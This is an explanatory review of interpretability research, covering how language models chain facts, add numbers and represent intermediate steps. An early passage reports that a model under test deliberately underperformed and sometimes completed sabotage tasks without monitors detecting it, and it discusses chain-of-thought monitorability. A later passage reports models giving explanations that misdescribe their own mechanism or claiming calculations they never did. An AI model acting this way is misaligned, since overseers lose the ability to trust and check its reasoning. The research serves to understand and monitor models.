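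Finally, the researchers tried to decode the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, subtracted the average reading over many questions, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model to interpret. This interpreter recovered the intermediate values 82–94% of the time. Without it, the right value was among the top two tokens in 35–85% of cases. The interpreter's advantage depended on the true values being in the list, so it was not simply solving the problems itself. However, the intermediate values in these tasks are all single numbers or names, and a less specific intermediate result might not show up as one token.

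### Unwritten reasoning in the newest models

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring a model's activations directly.

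In a related change, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading it is less likely to detect what the model is doing. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the drop as significant at most lengths of output.

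Astra's lower monitorability doesn't show that it can work out more in a single pass, because a model could do the same amount of reasoning internally and leave incriminating parts out of its text. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

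OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The depth limit gives this some support, because a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens. But the filler experiments show that tokens can help with a calculation without containing a hidden message, so a monitor that looks only for hidden messages would miss this use of them. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, to solve the equations without reasoning in words. Its score rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when it counted.

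## Tracing a multi-step answer through the layers

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes at once to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. One goes through Texas, and the other goes directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build these graphs.

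### Replacing the MLP layers

The graph needs parts that each have a recognisable meaning. One way to find such parts is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features. Leaving out constants, it calculates

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad x \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

The list $f$ has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions, but training penalises active features, so most entries are zero. In the earlier example of five features sharing a plane, a successful autoencoder would recover the five directions and indicate which features are present.

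A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains at one point in the network, but not how an MLP layer turned one set of features into another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each of its features typically combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear response. An investigator would have to follow all of those neurons to connect a feature before the layer with one after it.

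Transcoders are meant to avoid this problem. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a wide layer of features, only a few of which are active at once. Because it takes the place of the MLP, an investigator can connect its features directly without tracing the neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

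$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l}), \qquad \hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\,a^{l'}$$

Here $a^l$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $l$, and $\hat y^{\,l}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the real MLP output $y^l$. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y^{\,l}$ and $y^l$, plus a penalty for each active feature. The penalty levels off as a feature's activation grows, so it depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly.

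A cross-layer feature can write to many layers, which keeps the graph short. If five MLP layers in a row amplify the idea of Texas, one such feature can represent all five. But this can also make a real chain of steps look like a single direct one, so the graph may show fewer steps than the model took.

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers with their largest transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. They left out prompts on which the model was very confident, which made the test harder.

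### Building the graph

To study a single prompt, the researchers run the original model, record each head's attention pattern and how much the model rescales the residual stream, and hold both fixed. At every layer and position, they also measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output, and add it back as an error term. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

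With these parts fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later feature is linear. Suppose feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and the paths from its output vectors to the input vector of feature $t$ have a combined weight $w_{s \to t}$. Some paths run straight up the residual stream, while others pass through attention heads to another position. The edge from $s$ to $t$ in the graph has the strength

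$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. The feature fires if this total exceeds its threshold.

Here are some invented numbers for a feature that promotes the word "Austin" and has a threshold of 3:

| Source | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Texas features | 5 × 0.4 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" features | 4 × 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Dallas features, directly | 3 × 0.2 | 0.6 |
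| Error terms | | 0.3 |
| Total | | 4.1 |

Without the Texas features the total is 2.1, and without the "say a capital" features it is 2.9, so the feature needs both to fire. Cutting only the direct edge from Dallas leaves 3.5, and the feature still fires. Suppressing the Dallas features would lower the total further, because the Texas features also depend on them.

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the features and edges with little direct or indirect influence on the output. With the usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, and the graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. The researchers read text that activates each feature, label it, and group features with related meanings by hand.

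These graphs show what information an attention head moved, but not why it attended to one word instead of another. If part of solving a problem depends on which word a head attends to, the graph omits that step. Anthropic later extended the method to trace the features that lead a head to attend to a particular word.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to check it by intervening on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues suppress a group of features by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their usual values, then compare the effects with the graph's predictions. The technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

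Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, describes a library called Circuit Tracer that works with models including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin". The shortcut appears as a weaker direct edge from Dallas to the features that promote "Austin".

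The interventions were consistent with this picture. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

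The most specific test was the swap described earlier, in which replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from a second graph, made from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They could also change the answer by swapping in places that aren't US states, but they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly.

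Each hop in this example is a lookup, and the computation is in chaining them together. The California test isolates the chaining because the second lookup received a state that didn't come from the prompt and returned its capital, Sacramento, which a stored link from Dallas to Austin couldn't have produced.

The test doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. Suppressing Texas removes the two-step route's support for "Austin" and also pushes against that answer, which could outweigh a shortcut that matters in an undisturbed run. The Dallas prompt also isn't typical, because the researchers chose it from the roughly one in four prompts that their graphs explained satisfactorily.

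### When the second fact comes too late

The Dallas chain works only if the layers above the Texas features can look up the capital of Texas. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for failures that occur because the needed fact is available only in lower layers. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. They discarded questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the words "the performer of". They then compared correct answers with failures in which the model knew both facts separately.

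The researchers tested when each name became available by copying a vector from the question into another prompt, where it replaced a name the model was about to describe. If the model then described John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him. The table gives the average layer at which this first worked, using vectors from the end of "Imagine" for the intermediate answer and from the end of the question for the final answer.

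| Model and number of layers | Intermediate, correct cases | Intermediate, failures | Final answer, correct cases | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B, 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B, 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B, 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B, 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B, 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62% |

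In every model, the intermediate answer appeared first, usually in the lower layers. Attention knockout and two other tests also found information passing from "Imagine" to the end of the question, mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues concluded that the second lookup must rely on whatever the upper layers store. They also noted that the intermediate answer tended to appear later when the model failed, though this holds for only four of the six models and the gap is often small.

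The last column gives the results of a more direct test called back-patching. The researchers took the vector at the end of the question from a higher layer, inserted it at the same position in a lower layer, and let the model continue. The vector then goes through the layers in between a second time, with no outside information added.

These repair rates are upper limits. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer, and a failure counts as repaired if any one pair yields the right answer. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of yielding it by luck, 39% of failures would look repaired. But in Llama 2 13B, the successful repairs clustered where vectors from the upper layers were inserted into the lower ones, as expected if lookups happen late. That pattern would be surprising if most of the repairs were due to luck.

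A lookup can also fail because the intermediate answer has the wrong form. In the linear associative memory described earlier, suppose one matrix stores the link from "Imagine" to Lennon and a later one stores the link from Lennon to Ono:

$$W_1 k_{\text{Imagine}} = v_{\text{Lennon}}, \qquad W_2\, v_{\text{Lennon}} = (k_{\text{Lennon}} \cdot v_{\text{Lennon}})\, v_{\text{Ono}} + \text{noise}$$

How well the chain works depends on how much the value the first matrix returns for Lennon overlaps with the key the second matrix uses for him. With an overlap of 0.1, the right answer would score about 0.1, while the highest wrong score in a memory of 10,000 facts was about 0.4. The model could therefore answer both single questions correctly and still fail the combined one.

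*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found this mismatch in transformers trained on artificial facts. Patching the result of the first hop into the model never produced the right final answer for chains outside the range of its training. Adding training examples that map each intermediate entity to itself restored the ability by teaching the model to treat the entity the same way as an output and as an input. In a related test on their eight-layer transformer, Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer 5 vector for an intermediate entity with the vector for the same entity from a different question. As training went on, the final answer more often stayed correct after the swap. They interpret this growing agreement between contexts as the cause of the model's ability to chain new facts.

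Even a model that retrieves the intermediate answer in a usable form may fail to move past it. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou studied prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". As *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) summarises their account, the upper layers at the word "mother" can promote the mother's name so strongly that it outweighs her husband's. Yu and colleagues improved accuracy by letting lower layers read upper-layer activations from other positions, so that information from the upper layers can reach the layers that hold the next fact.

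### Answers that appear before the intermediate step

If a model worked through every chain in order, the first intermediate answer would become readable before the final one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions with up to four hops, using the same method of copying vectors into another prompt. They compared the first intermediate answer at the end of the subject's name with the final answer at the end of the question. These are the results for questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

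| Hops | First intermediate answer, average layer | Final answer, average layer | Questions with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

On four-hop questions, the final answer usually became readable before the result of the first hop did. Liu and colleagues argue that the lower layers recall many facts suggested by the whole question, including some from later hops, and that attention in the upper layers then selects the answer.

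The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the last row suggests. Vectors from low layers often make the model describe a random common country or city, which can match the right answer by accident. When the researchers kept only the outputs most similar to the question, the final answer's lead on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the filter. In GPT-J, the other model they tested, the four-hop averages weren't reversed, with the first intermediate answer at layer 5.4 and the final one at 9.5.

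An answer can also be readable early without the model relying on it. A question that ends by asking for an official language might make "English" readable before the model has identified the country. To check the effect on the output, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject's name in one run, then copied single activations from that run into a normal one. In GPT-J, replacing lower-layer activations at the end of the question did more damage than replacing them at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, it did much less damage. So the early trace of the answer seems to matter least in the model where the reversal is clearest.

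Their account also suggests that back-patching, which inserts a later vector into a lower layer, might work by strengthening the model's early, loose recall of the answer rather than by giving it a second chance to look up a fact. Biran and colleagues' repair rates are consistent with both explanations. An intervention like the California swap can help tell them apart because it changes only the intermediate answer, and researchers can predict the particular new output that should result.

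A model may both follow the steps in order and guess early within one answer. The direct edge from Dallas to "Austin" could make "Austin" readable before the Texas features have had any effect, even though the final choice still depends on Texas. An investigator reading layer by layer would then find the steps in the wrong order and might wrongly conclude that the model took no steps.

### Tracing the same answer in neurons

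Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and its features may not be the parts the model uses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces answers through the model's own neurons.

They argue that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly by measuring the output vector of an MLP layer, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring each neuron's activation before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. They also changed how they estimated a neuron's importance, multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's score while holding attention patterns and other non-linear parts fixed, much as in an attribution graph.

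In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right verb after a subject, such as "are" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference when the researchers set every other neuron to its average activation. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features needed about as many parts.

inneratom-ai found that models need tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The two results are compatible. Arora and colleagues measured only the choice between two forms of a verb, and the other neurons still supplied their average contributions. A circuit for one choice can be small even if the whole prediction uses much of the network.

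For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They hand-picked 23 of these whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Dallas neurons were in layers 0 and 5, the Texas neurons in 6 and 21, and the "say Austin" neurons in 30 and 31, which is roughly the order a two-step route would need.

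Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". Suppressing the two Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state, such as "Texas". This suggests that the model had completed the first lookup but not the second.

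The labels don't accurately describe every neuron in their groups. One of the Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". The published explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, which also scored highly, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

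Neurons are part of the model, so a graph built from them needs no error terms for what a substitute MLP failed to reproduce. Using them also requires no extra training, which makes it practical to compare a model at many stages of its development. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, which removes one of the reasons researchers gave for abandoning neurons.

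Learned features are more useful than neurons when one neuron has several functions. Tigges and colleagues, who argue for studying neurons, accept that some are genuinely polysemantic, and a transcoder with millions of features can give each function its own feature. It can also combine many neurons that do the same job into one feature, which makes the graph easier to read. But training may split one concept into several features, or combine steps that the model takes separately.

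The direct comparison so far is between neurons and sparse autoencoders, mainly on grammar, so it doesn't settle how neurons compare with cross-layer transcoders. For the Dallas question, both methods show the same route to the answer, but they were applied to different models. Building both kinds of graph for one model would be a better test, because an intermediate step that appeared in both would be less likely to be a product of the method.

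## Finding the algorithm a model uses for arithmetic

Arithmetic is easier to trace than a question about state capitals, which has no standard procedure to compare the model's steps with. Researchers can calculate the right answer for every input, write the candidate methods as formulas, and check those formulas against a network's activations.

### Adding on a circle

The most complete explanation so far is of a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. A 12-hour clock adds hours modulo 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

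The network places the numbers around a circle. It turns a number $a$ into an angle $wa$ and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which takes only multiplication and addition:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

The score for each possible answer $c$ is

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

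which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

On the 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 6 is at 180 degrees, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The first two formulas give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which puts it at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

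On a single circle of 113 numbers, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. The network therefore uses five circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, with $w = 2\pi k/113$ for $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five. An answer that is too high by 8, for example, scores 0.998 on the first circle but −0.99 on the second.

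Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a formula built from sines and cosines on a single circle. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with the values from their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. Removing everything except the five circles' contributions from the final scores lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the account leaves out were slightly hurting performance. Removing the five circles instead reduced performance to chance.

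The researchers also tracked the network's change from recall to computation. It memorised the training examples within about 1,400 passes through them. Over the next 8,000 passes, it developed the circular method, which also works on new sums, but its test scores on those sums stayed low. The scores jumped only when training removed the memorised answers. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

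### Different methods for the same task

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock. When they fixed the attention heads to attend equally to both numbers, the network learned another method, the Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2. The Clock method has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, whereas the Pizza method needs only absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute.

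The Pizza fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 8 and 2 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 9 and 3, although the two sums differ. This weakness appears in the formulas for the scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

In the network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who tested only the Clock formula might have concluded from the 75% that it was mostly right. Accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three, because each circle fails on different inputs.

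A network's width and the strength of its attention determined which method it learned, though many networks used neither. Only 34% of one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy met the researchers' strict test for arranging numbers in circles, and the share was 6–12% for networks with two to four layers.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits share a single, more abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in an image generator trained to add pictures of numbers, so the method is not limited to transformers trained on symbols.

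Modular multiplication was harder to explain than modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks used all the frequencies about equally, with no obvious pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this result to the use of coordinates that suited addition but not multiplication. Coordinates suited to multiplication show that the network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition.

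Multiplication modulo 7 shows how this works. The powers of 3, from $3^0$ to $3^5$, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 4 by 5, the network can add their exponents, 4 and 5, to get 9. The remainders repeat every six steps, so an exponent of 9 gives the same remainder as an exponent of 3, which is 6. This matches the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. A researcher looking at the numbers in their usual order would not see the circle that the network uses.

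### Addition in full language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their sums don't usually wrap around. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied problems such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B and three other models. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance.

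Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to particular remainders. Each rule adds a little to the score of the right answer, 158, and the model's output depends on the combined scores. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and regard it as neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation.

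Ninety-one percent of the important neurons matched at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type should help with from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. When the model made a mistake, it usually had plenty of relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than normal.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama-3 models still use many of the same neurons when an arithmetic problem is written in words or Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of addition and subtraction failures. The neurons can therefore deliver the answer whatever the problem's format, but the copied activations come from layers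 where the answer is already readable, so they may supply the answer instead of repairing the calculation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. For the numbers 0 to 99, they approximated the residual stream as

$$h_a \approx C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

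where the list contains one cosine and one sine for each period $T$, and $C$ is a fitted matrix. The circle with period 10 holds the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even. A circle combined with the straight-line term $a$ forms a spiral, so they call the whole structure a helix.

In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last position, MLP layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by patching the helix for the first number into a run with a different number. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the model's actual vector and 3.1 for a polynomial. They inferred that the model rotates one helix by the other, as in the Clock, but could not isolate the rotation.

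Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines the two paths to add 36 and 59. The rough path adds a number near 36 to one near 60 and activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path gives the last digit, 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model needs no separate step for carrying. A rough estimate of 89 would instead lead to 85, which is ten too low.

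The last-digit lookup also works outside explicit sums. It was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

### One addition module for months and numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the most direct link between neurons and circular representations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and could have added them modulo 12.

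When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Answering 114 makes sense if the model relies on circles whose periods divide 100, because 14 and 114 occupy the same position on all of them. When the model had named the wrong month, the copied state still gave the right sum in 63% of the tests, so in those cases the mistake came from converting the sum back to a month.

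The addition happens largely in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off the layer's other neurons instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, describes this as solving several small problems in parallel. For 6+8, the answers include 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10.

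Each neuron in this model multiplies two readings of its input. On questions about months, days and hours, each reading responds to a different number in about 17 of the 28 neurons. The Clock formulas require multiplication, so these neurons may perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. On ordinary sums, however, both readings respond to both numbers.

This explanation is incomplete. Feucht and colleagues could change the answer by moving the sum around its circles only after enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size, which suggests that the model also uses other information. They didn't study how the model converts a sum of 14 to February, and they examined only one model.

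### Do these accounts conflict?

The percentages in these studies measure different things, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Predict the tiny network's scores from a formula | 95% of variation explained |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Keep the important components of Llama3-8B and average out the rest | 96% of the right answer's relative score kept |
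| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Keep 1% of GPT-J's neurons and average out the rest | 80% of problems completed |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Replace the inputs to those neurons with fitted formulas | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
| Feucht and colleagues | Keep 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with other layers intact | 86% accuracy, down from 95% |

Keeping some parts of a model and removing others shows where the calculation happens, but checking a description of what those parts do requires replacing them with the formula it gives. Nikankin and colleagues didn't replace neurons with the rules assigned to them, and a neuron could count as matching a rule with an overlap of just over 60%. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku has no comparable overall figure.

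For addition, the accounts mostly describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that fires when the sum is even follows a simple rule, but it also detects a position on the circle with period 2. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 covers a stretch of the number line, much like the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The last-digit path corresponds to the circle with period 10. Goodfire suggests that models need several circles because large ones are imprecise. For example, 16 and 17 are hard to tell apart on a circle with period 100 but lie on opposite sides of a circle with period 2.

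Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons form an organised procedure. If they do, the outputs of all the neurons with the same period should add up to a vector that points to the correct position on the circle. Feucht and colleagues found this pattern when the model calculated what time it would be four hours after 18:00. A collection of unrelated rules wouldn't have to produce it, so "bag of heuristics" seems to understate how well the neurons fit together for addition of small numbers.

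The evidence is weaker for other operations. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the helix recovered 5.2 of a possible 7.9 points, less than a general-purpose summary of the same size did. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. Most of these studies used numbers that fit into a single token, so models that read one digit at a time must need further steps.

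### Longer sums

A model that writes a long sum from left to right has to anticipate each carry before it writes the digits that cause it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, using sums of three 10-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

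Here $r_1$ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ is the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down.

In 145 + 132 + 124, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 11, so the carry potential $\Phi$ for the hundreds is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01. The carry is 1, and the answer is 401. If the model's estimate of $\Phi$ were slightly low, at 0.99, the carry would be 0 and the answer would begin with 3. The account therefore predicts errors of one digit when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, and the errors in Qwen3-4B followed this pattern.

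When the model wrote a wrong digit, probes could often still read the right one from the same activations. Wen and colleagues corrected many mistakes by reading the column total and the carry potential separately. The activations therefore contained the information needed for the right answer, but a probe may combine that information in a way the model doesn't.

### Asking a model how it added

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 describes a correct way to add, but it doesn't match the two paths the researchers traced. They checked whether the mismatch came from using a different prompt, and found the same features in the graph for the conversation containing the explanation as in the graph for the bare sum.

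Anthropic's researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where most explanations presumably describe the school method, but it learned to add through weight adjustments that gave it no description of the method it uses. A fluent explanation with the right answer can therefore still be wrong about the mechanism, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error because both methods give 95.

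This is one example from an older model, so it doesn't show how often self-reports are wrong. The model's explanation was also partly right, because it did use a memorised result for 6 plus 9. A self-report can suggest a mechanism to look for, but the evidence has to come from the activations.

The same caution applies to reasoning that a model writes before its answer, although such reasoning can be accurate. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude calculated the square root of 0.64 and had features for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led there.

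### Why other tasks are harder to explain

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. Tasks less well defined than arithmetic lack several things that made even partial explanations of it possible.

Researchers can run a network on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and plot how each neuron responds, but nobody can list every argument a model might have to judge, or order the arguments along two axes. Researchers also knew what to look for when studying how a network adds, because the formulas for rotating a circle are centuries old. They have no agreed formula for whether an argument is convincing, so they have nothing comparable to substitute for the model's activations.

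Even a known formula helps only with similar problems. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the Fourier transforms used to explain modular addition are specific to that task. Modular multiplication looked disorderly until researchers changed coordinates, even though they fully understood the mathematics. Nanda and colleagues also needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network, and expected larger models to require automated methods.

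Much of the difficulty already arises in ordinary uses of addition. In the citation to *Polymer*, the researchers could trace how the model added 36 to the year before the journal was founded, but they could not fully explain how it recognised that the citation required addition or how it chose which numbers to add.

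## Translating internal states into words

Researchers could trace addition because they knew which steps to look for. For most questions, they first have to find out what a model represents partway through its layers. Several tools translate an activation into words. They might show that a model represents Texas before it answers "Austin", but not how it computed Texas.

### The logit lens and the J-lens

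The logit lens, used in several of the studies above, applies the model's final scoring step to a middle layer. This assumes that middle layers represent a concept in the same direction as the last layer, which is roughly true near the end of the network but not in earlier layers. On a question about the colour of Mars, the logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Below about 58% of the model's depth, it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

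The tuned lens is meant to fix this by using a linear map at each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. But it tends not to show the intermediate steps. On the same question, it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, with "Mars" ranked lower.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a change in the activation would affect what the model writes:

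$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

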